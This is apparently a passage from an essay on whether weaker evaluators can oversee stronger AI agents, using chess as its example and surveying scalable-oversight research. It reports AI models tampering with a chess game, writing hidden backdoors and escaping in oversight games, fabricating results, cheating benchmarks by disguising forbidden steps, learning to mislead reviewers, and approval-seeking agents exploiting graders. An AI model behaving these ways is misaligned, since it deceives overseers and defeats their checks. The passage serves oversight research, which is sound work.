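Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those the models gave when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 percent, includes an even split. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If titled players disagree this often about which explanation is better, a club player can hardly rely on how convincing an explanation seems.

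The paper also cautions that its score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. A motif can reliably separate good positions from bad ones even if the engine chose the move for some other reason. Such a motif may be enough for judging the move, but it is less useful for predicting the engine's later moves, because the motif and the engine's real reason may point to different ones.

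Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judged explanations by how well a player could use them. Stockfish found the best moves in a puzzle, along with up to three replies for the opponent at each turn, and a language model described the plan in words. Another player, usually a language model, tried to solve the puzzle with this description. At each turn, the researchers tested the player against up to three replies and continued with the one it handled worst, so a description that covered only the expected line would do badly.

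Over 100 puzzles, the descriptions led to better play than no help, but usually to worse play than Stockfish's raw moves. Telling the player only which ideas mattered, such as a fork or the safety of the king, typically helped little. A player who knows there is a fork still has to find it. Cui and colleagues report that their descriptions also helped people, but warn against relying on language models as substitutes for people in such tests.

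### Moves that a weaker partner can follow

A stronger agent can also help by choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs to do this and tested them in two team games. In most of these tests, the weaker partner was Maia 1100, the version of Maia trained on games by players rated about 1100 on Lichess.

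In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two may not consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses the move. Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker partner, he often picks worse moves that suit the partner better.

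One of the new programs, which Hamade and colleagues call an expector, is designed to plan for its partner's mistakes. For each possible move, it averages its team's chances of winning over the four possible outcomes of the next two coin tosses. Another, called the tree agent, adds a search to Maia's evaluation of positions and does not use a strong engine. Each played on a team with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives their best results.

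| Program | Score in a team game against Leela and Maia | Score in ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66% (tag team) | 14% |
| Tree agent | 60% (hand and brain) | 0.5% |

The expector was about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, and the tree agent about 920 points weaker, as calculated from their scores with the Elo formula. Yet both were better partners for Maia than Leela was. A second copy of Maia was not a good senior partner, so being weak was not enough by itself.

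Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's Maia partner reduced it by 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. The 0.84-point difference between the Maias was four times the 0.21-point difference between the expector and Leela.

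Some of that gap came from the expector leading the opposing Maia into mistakes, rather than from helping. Knowing which moves a weaker player is likely to get wrong makes a program a good partner, but Miller and colleagues' hostile adviser would need the same knowledge.

Hamade and colleagues propose calling an agent's moves interpretable if a weaker agent can follow them up effectively. This definition makes interpretability measurable, but it does not require the weaker agent to understand anything. Maia's skill stayed the same, and it did better because the expector gave it easier positions. That would help the club player win games but not judge the rook sacrifice. A human partner might also respond differently from Maia.

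### Persuasion and better judgement

An explanation can make an evaluator accept more good decisions without making the evaluator any better at telling good decisions from bad ones. Suppose again that an agent errs in 2 percent of its decisions and, before seeing any explanations, the evaluator rejects 80 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the good decisions. The other two rows show two ways the agent's explanations might change these rejection rates.

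| Evaluator | Errors rejected | Good decisions rejected | Chance that a rejected decision is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| More trusting | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| Better at judging | 80% | 5% | 25% |

The more trusting evaluator now raises half as many false alarms, but accepts 12 errors in every 1,000 decisions instead of 4. Its rejections are no more informative than before. The other evaluator also raises half as many false alarms, but without missing any more errors.

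If a researcher showed these evaluators only good decisions, both would reject 5 percent, and the researcher could not tell them apart. A test of whether explanations improve judgement must therefore also include bad decisions, defended as well as the agent can defend them. Willis did this with his second position, and his reader accepted a blunder. The studies of honest help did not, but Schut and colleagues had another safeguard. Their grandmasters had to find moves in new positions without any analysis, so trusting AlphaZero would not have helped them.

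One of those grandmasters looked through AlphaZero's plan for a position where it was a pawn down. AlphaZero pressed forward instead of trying to win the pawn back. "Seems convincing to me," the grandmaster commented. In a new puzzle based on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could keep the extra material.

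## How far do the lessons of chess carry over to open-ended work?

When the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move, the researchers could still grade the grandmaster's answer by comparing it with a stronger player's choice. Suppose a city asks an AI agent how to reduce traffic deaths, and the agent recommends removing the traffic lights from forty junctions. The city's planners find this as odd as the club player finds the rook sacrifice, but they have much less to check it against.

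### What chess supplies

Unlike the club player, who can list every legal move, the planners can't list everything a city might do about traffic. They therefore can't compare the proposal with every alternative, and may never notice that a better one is missing.

Chess also has a final result that both players accept. The city can count deaths, but its residents may disagree about how much extra travel time a saved life justifies. The planners would also have to wait years for the count to give a clear answer. If the forty junctions together have ten deaths a year, a drop to seven is no bigger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation. A chess researcher can replay the same position thousands of times, but the planners could not rerun those years with the lights on.

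Most studies of chess decisions use an engine stronger than the players to judge them. In open-ended work, the best available judge is usually a group of human experts, who often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

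Finally, a chess engine can only output moves, while an agent with access to a computer can do other things. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues report that some models told to win at chess tampered with the game instead of playing it.

Many tasks fall somewhere between chess and traffic policy. For example, we can't list all the ways to write a faster program, but we can time the result. How far the lessons of chess apply to a task depends on which of these aids the task has.

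### When the evaluator lacks the facts

The club player could in principle work out from the board why the rook sacrifice is good, but the planners may be unable to work out why removing traffic lights would help, however long they think, because the reason depends on a fact about drivers that the planners don't know.

Arbital calls this strong uncontainability, and it puts the planners in the position of the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint. That reader could follow a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but not the blueprint, because it relies on unfamiliar facts, such as how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure.

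The example assumes that nobody runs or explains the machine. If someone ran it, even an 11th-century householder would feel the room getting cooler and know that the design worked, though not why. A trial can therefore make up for missing knowledge when the goal is easy to observe and the trial is safe, but it may reveal little about side effects. For example, many 20th-century air conditioners contained refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and nobody could have discovered this from the drop in room temperature.

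Work that baffles one evaluator may be clear to another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) includes this in its definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning finds later ones harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes later ones easier to predict.

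Random noise fails this test because seeing more of it never helps an observer predict what comes next. A perfect tic-tac-toe program fails because it soon has nothing new to show. An engine that kept improving might pass when judged by a club player and fail when judged by a much stronger engine. A system that plays chess can therefore be open-ended by this definition, even though chess is not open-ended work in the ordinary sense, because it has fixed options and a final score.

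The more hopeful lesson for evaluators is that they may be able to learn some of a stronger agent's ideas. The four grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after studying its lines, which suggests they learned some of its ideas. If planners can learn from the traffic agent's advice in the same way, studying its past recommendations and their results should make them better at judging new ones.

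### Oversight games between language models

In chess, a player who is 400 Elo points weaker has an expected score of about 0.09. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how a gap of the same size affects a language model's ability to oversee another. The researchers used four games between a Guard, which tries to catch or stop the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

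| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success when Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debates gave the judge almost no advantage over guessing. Debate still looks much better than the other three games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins those games.

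The last three figures are close to the weaker player's expected score in chess, but this resemblance means little because a 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena may be worth much more or much less than 400 points in a particular game. In the debates, stronger models were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges did better. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis were more often able to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

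Engels and colleagues calculated all four percentages from lines fitted to the ratings, not by counting games won. The percentages also allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so they chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

Intermediate steps help only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more able, the Guard has an even chance. With one intermediate model, the Guard leads by 200 points in each of two checks, so the chance of passing both is 0.76², or 58 percent. With four checks, the chance of passing all of them falls to 52 percent, because the extra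 opportunities to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally able Houdini, a single check would succeed 9 percent of the time, and two checks would both succeed 6 percent of the time.

The games are simplified, and one of them, Wargames, has no independent result. Another language model wrote the story and decided at the end whether the AI system had escaped. A different model in that role might have produced different winners from the same plans.

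### Turning a judgement into small checks

A weak judge can do better when it answers narrow questions and leaves the logic to a conventional program. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a user's instructions into exact rules and to extract the relevant facts from a record of the agent's actions. A solver, a program that applies fixed logic, then checks whether the facts satisfy those rules.

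In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for no more than $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total meets the budget rule, but the hotel booking fails the date rule because it starts a day early. A model that judged the whole trip at once might overlook the error.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on agents that sometimes invented results instead of admitting failure. The agents and judges were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each size of agent, the judges examined 200 deceptive records and 200 honest ones. When language models judged directly, their accuracy fell from 78–85 percent on the smallest agents to 62–71 percent on the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91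 and 96 percent, and even the smallest judge was right about the largest agent more than 90 percent of the time.

The method did less well on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, where instructions can contain many connected requirements. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, its accuracy there ranged from 64 to 82 percent, depending on the agent. The answer key used to compare methods is also open to question, because it was the majority verdict of three leading language models that each judged every record three times. If all three models made the same mistake, a judge that also made it would have been marked correct.

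Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's mistakes in translating the instructions or extracting the facts. The Paris example itself contains a mistranslation. The user wants the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule requires only that check-in is not before arrival. A booking from 17 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a room for a night. The solver would have proved that the trip satisfied the wrong rule.

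This approach would let the planners check whether the traffic proposal stays within the budget and the law. But they can't write an exact rule for whether it is good policy, so they would still have to make that central judgement.

### When people judge a model's answers

In early tests of debate, weak judges needed help because they lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that only the models could read. After a debate, language-model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without help.

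*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) tested more kinds of task later that year, with weak language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks. The earlier test therefore seems to have succeeded partly because the debaters could quote evidence that the judge had not seen.

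An adviser who is wrong half the time also makes deference look worse than it usually is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model they were judging was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions, and the model, an early version of GPT-4, was right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

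Someone who accepts every answer a model gives in such a test scores 75 percent. To do better, an evaluator has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Over 100 questions, an evaluator who rejects 40 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones would correct 10 answers and spoil 15, lowering the score to 70 percent. If the model improves to 95 percent and the evaluator's rejection rates stay the same, the score rises only to 78 percent, 17 points below the score from accepting every answer.

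In the second study, participants knew that the model sometimes made mistakes and could research its answers online. They still became more confident in those answers, including the incorrect ones, so looking for evidence did not reliably protect them from the model's mistakes.

Earlier research by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had been more encouraging. People who talked with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people may have simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which takes little skill at judging the model. That strategy works only while the evaluator knows things the model doesn't.

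A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, fits this explanation. People and AI systems together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI system was better, the combination usually did worse than the system alone, which is also the problem for a club player who overrules a much stronger engine.

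### When the more convincing side is not more accurate

An evaluator who can't check a claim may judge it by the quality of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be a poor guide. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again.

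The human persuaders included 56 experienced competitive debaters. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses for changing people's minds. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than that. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them, they did not improve significantly.

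The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information they could deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Persuasion generally increased with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. Participants noticed few of the errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

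The effect extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later.

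These participants were giving opinions on policy questions, most of which have no known correct answer. Someone checking an agent's work for errors might have been more careful. The results still give the planners a reason not to treat a long, well-informed case for removing traffic lights as evidence that the idea is sound. They could ask the agent for fewer claims and check each one. Shortening the argument would not in itself make it more accurate, but the planners would have time to verify more of it.

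### When experts know the question better than the agent

To test AI agents on open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers, and so knew the questions well, graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that analyses tables. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and computers for running experiments.

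Both papers failed, the first scoring 2 out of 6 and the second 1. The agents had completed the engineering and proposed ideas similar to the authors' early approaches, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that type would work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures when it was run on one of the questions.

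The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One, which could see only the finished paper, found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. It never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents treated serious criticisms much like minor ones, and usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

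Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who knew the field well to predict what would happen. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The agents fixed every technical problem except one software bug. The collaborators were roughly right to doubt the research, but they badly underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

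Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The main limit for this report is that the reviewers were stronger than the agents. They had spent months on the same questions and could recognise poor work. If an agent found a better answer than theirs by an unfamiliar route, their position would be more like the club player's.

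### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worry most about cases in which nobody can recognise poor work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. At the end, someone has to estimate how likely the next, more capable system is to be pursuing a hidden goal.

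Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is correct. Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard, though people may still do them well, such as when recognising a bus in a photograph. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues include in this group the task of judging how much a safety test reveals about a system's behaviour outside the test.

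One argument is that training agents to satisfy human reviewers concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent's reports contain 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. If training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 9 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones remain, so more than half are now of the kind reviewers usually miss.

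| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 90 | 9 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 82 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 18 | 10 |

The number of errors that reviewers catch falls by almost 90 percent, but the number they miss falls by less than half. Anyone who used the first figure to measure progress would be far too optimistic. Reviewers now miss a larger share of the remaining errors, but this does harm only if people trust the reports more than the modest drop in missed errors justifies, or if training creates new subtle errors.

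Training may make undetected errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. People with a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. The experiment used models from 2024 and gave people little time, so its figures do not measure how often the effect occurs in current systems.

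Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a system is scheming might name the test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the system that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. If agents produce many reports, reviewers will have less time for each one, which could make such mistakes harder to find.

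Even reports without errors can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such assumptions may be hard to identify when copies of one model have done all the research.

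In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists took decades to abandon the idea that light travels through a substance called the aether, but their mistake hurt nobody. A mistaken safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

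### Work that a test can score

The Institute's argument should apply least where researchers can measure the outcome instead of asking reviewers for an opinion. An early example comes from Burns and colleagues in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), who trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

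share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60 percent, and a strong model scores 70 percent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 percent when trained on correct labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap between 60 and 80. The strong models generally did better than their weak supervisors, but on chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share of the gap the further ahead of their supervisors they were. Calculating this share also requires correct answers, so it can be done for chess puzzles but not for traffic policy.

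In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents devised training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A separate program calculated the scores, so the agents never saw the test questions.

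A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so the agents could not succeed by improving one result and ignoring the others. A method that covered half the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

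For each kind of behaviour, the method that scored highest also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations that Petri, a separate auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. The Institute's argument predicts this kind of failure, and the researchers could detect it by using several different tests together with a hidden one.

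Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people, collecting ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, so luck probably inflated it.

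A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and it may share the agents' blind spots because they are copies of the same model.

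Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. People had already decided which behaviours were bad and which tests measured them, and these are the kind of fuzzy decisions that worry the Institute. An agent can't reduce a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. The results therefore support automation where good tests exist, but they don't show how to tell whether the tests cover what matters.

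In a further experiment, a slightly weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet did not have to understand everything Opus could do, because it could use the audit to see which changes helped. But the same audit also produced the final score, so the experiment lacked the hidden benchmark that made the main results more convincing.

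## Does an evaluator's limited lookahead mean that the agent is unsafe?

Weaker evaluators miss many of a stronger agent's errors, so it is tempting to conclude that any agent able to see further than its evaluator is unsafe. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent sees further ahead than the evaluator.
2. The evaluator therefore cannot verify some of the agent's decisions.
3. Harmful decisions may therefore pass unnoticed.
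4. The agent is therefore unsafe.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, state versions of the first three steps. They note that AlphaGo's strategies were opaque even to top experts. They expect AI systems to outgrow people's ability to detect the systems' failures reliably, and warn that people may not notice when a strange strategy is bad rather than brilliant. But they do not take the fourth step. In January 2025, they thought existing systems could do only limited harm and advised against training them with the extra protection the paper proposes.

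Soares and Fallenstein (2014) come closer to it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where they warn that unpredictable behaviour by smarter-than-human systems could be catastrophic "if they are not aligned with human interests". That condition is about the agent's goals, which aren't included in any of the four steps.

### Why the last step fails

The club player cannot verify a full-strength chess engine's rook sacrifice because the engine searches much further ahead. But if the engine can only output moves, the worst it can do is lose a game. A landmine has no lookahead, and anyone who knows where it is can predict exactly what it will do, but it is far more dangerous than the engine.

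The expected number of harmful decisions that get past an evaluator is

N × h × m

where *N* is the number of decisions, *h* the share of them that are seriously harmful and *m* the share of those that the evaluator accepts. Limited lookahead raises *m*. If *h* is zero, no harm gets through even when the evaluator accepts everything. If *h* is 5 percent and the evaluator catches nine harmful decisions in ten, 50 still get through in every 10,000. The first three steps of the argument concern *m*, but the fourth also needs a claim about *h*.

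A verdict based on lookahead alone would also change with the evaluator. The same engine would be unsafe when the club player watches it and safe when a stronger engine does. Safety can reasonably be treated as a property of the whole arrangement, including the supervision, and a better evaluator does reduce the danger from an agent that sometimes chooses harm. But if the agent never chooses harm, weak supervision does not make it dangerous.

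The first three steps instead support the conclusion that inspecting decisions cannot certify the agent as safe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an agent makes one harmful decision in every hundred, and otherwise it makes none. A perfect judge who examined 1,000 decisions and found nothing wrong could lower that chance to about one in 200,000. An evaluator who accepts harmful decisions as readily as good ones would produce the same record for either kind of agent, so the chance would stay at 10 percent and the inspection would give no evidence that the agent was safe or unsafe.

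### The same agent at different stakes

An evaluator who cannot certify an agent still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose that a decision has a 1 percent chance of being an error, that a good decision gains 1 unit, and that refusing it gains and loses nothing. If an error costs 50, accepting gains on average

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

If an error causes a loss of 1,000, accepting loses 9.01 on average. In general, accepting yields an average gain when the chance of an error is below 1/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the loss from an error.

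| Cost of an error | Average result of accepting | Accepting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.49 | 1.96% |
| 99 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

The agent, the evaluator and the error rate are the same in every row, so an evaluator who refuses the decision in the last row has not found anything wrong with the agent.

Higher stakes also require more evidence. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1.96 percent, an evaluator who can recognise every error must check about 150 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. For an error rate below 0.1 percent, the evaluator must check about 3,000.

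Averages are a poor guide when a single error could be fatal to a company. The company can earn back an occasional loss of 50, but if a loss of 1,000 would destroy it, there would be no later gains to offset that loss. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent decisions is 63 percent.

### Who should have to prove it?

When nobody has shown that an agent is safe or unsafe, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. It could fall on the developer, who knows the design, can run tests that outsiders cannot, and may receive the gain while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining the developer 1 and a 1% chance of an error that causes a total loss of 1,000, of which the developer bears only 50. By going ahead, the developer gains 0.49 on average, while everyone together loses 9.01.

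Soares and Fallenstein set a high standard for such a proof. They argue that because the stakes are so high, extensive testing combined with a feeling that the system will keep working is not enough. They want a formal understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why we should expect the system to solve it. They are arguing for doing certain research first rather than for a legal rule, but their argument gives a reason to ask for more than a good test record.

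A test can mislead by leaving out something that seemed irrelevant. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described a program that searched for a circuit to produce a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would have had no nearby computers, so the program would not have found this solution there.

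Demanding proof also means rejecting good decisions. With the numbers above, refusing 100 decisions that nobody can verify prevents one error on average and gives up 99 good decisions. If each good decision is worth one unit, the refusals lose 49 units overall when the error would have done 50 units of harm, and save 901 when it would have done 1,000. Refusing may also do harm of its own, which these sums leave out. For example, a patient who will probably die without treatment may be harmed if the doctor refuses a treatment because they cannot fully verify it.

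A standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Soares and Fallenstein say that part of the understanding they want must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. A ban may be acceptable for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, but it makes little sense for one that recommends chess moves. It seems more reasonable to make the burden of proof grow with the harm an agent could do.

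### An agent that looks for the evaluator's mistakes

The argument from limited lookahead becomes much stronger if the agent is trying to win the evaluator's approval. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, considers a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. If the actor's only aim is a high rating, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader mistakenly rates highly.

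Turner and Garrett Baker illustrate this with a mother who can choose what her child will care about. In one version the child cares about working hard, and in the other he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. While the mother is smarter than the child, both versions behave alike. But she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. As the child who cares about her ratings learns to predict them, he works less and spends more time by the gym. A far more intelligent version might find a string of symbols that makes her give an enormous rating to anything.

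Deeper search makes this worse. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but fools the grader into rating it above every harmless plan. An actor that picks the highest-rated plan it finds will choose a harmful one whenever its search includes such a plan, and the more plans it searches, the more likely that is.

| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
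| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The grader is equally good in every row, so a grader with a tiny error rate on randomly chosen plans can still be wrong about almost every plan such an actor submits.

This fills the gap in the original argument, but only for some agents. A plan that fools the grader may be useless without being harmful, like time spent near the gym teacher. The agent also has to want approval, which Turner distinguishes from having been trained with approval. A child praised for hard work may come to like working rather than study the parent's weaknesses. Training can also favour errors that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, without producing an agent that searches for them.

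One proposed way to keep an approval-seeking agent in check is to improve the grader as fast as the agent, on the theory that plans are easier to check than to make. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs its plan to exploit the grader. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

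Someone pointed out to Turner that an actor could not exploit a grader that gives full marks to one exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and zero to every other plan. Turner accepted the point and narrowed his claim to real-world plans that people could not have specified themselves. That limit matters because an agent that can only submit text to a sound proof checker can get a fixed statement approved only by proving it. Turner also grants that the problem should be mild when the agent has few possible actions, but if those actions include writing a few paragraphs of English, he expects a clever agent to find text that misleads the grader.

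In another proposal, quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, the agent aims to do fairly well instead of as well as possible. For example, it could pick at random from the top-rated 1 percent of plans in some trusted collection. If one plan in a million in the collection is harmful, harmful plans can make up at most one in 10,000 of that top group, even if they all get the highest rating. Turner notes, as do Farquhar and colleagues, that the difficulty is choosing the right collection and percentage.

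Turner prefers to build an agent that cares about the task itself, like the child who wants to work hard. Such an agent would have no reason to search for the evaluator's mistakes. But the evaluator would still be uncertain whether it had such an agent, just as the mother cannot tell at first which child she has, because both behave alike.

### Steps whose value the evaluator can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues try to stop an agent from learning plans that its overseer does not understand, without relying on the overseer to detect bad plans. Their method aims to prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would not want if they understood it. The researchers are particularly concerned about multi-step hacks, because an early step may look harmless and lead to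 reward only later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent favour actions that lead to high rewards later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, cuts that connection:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

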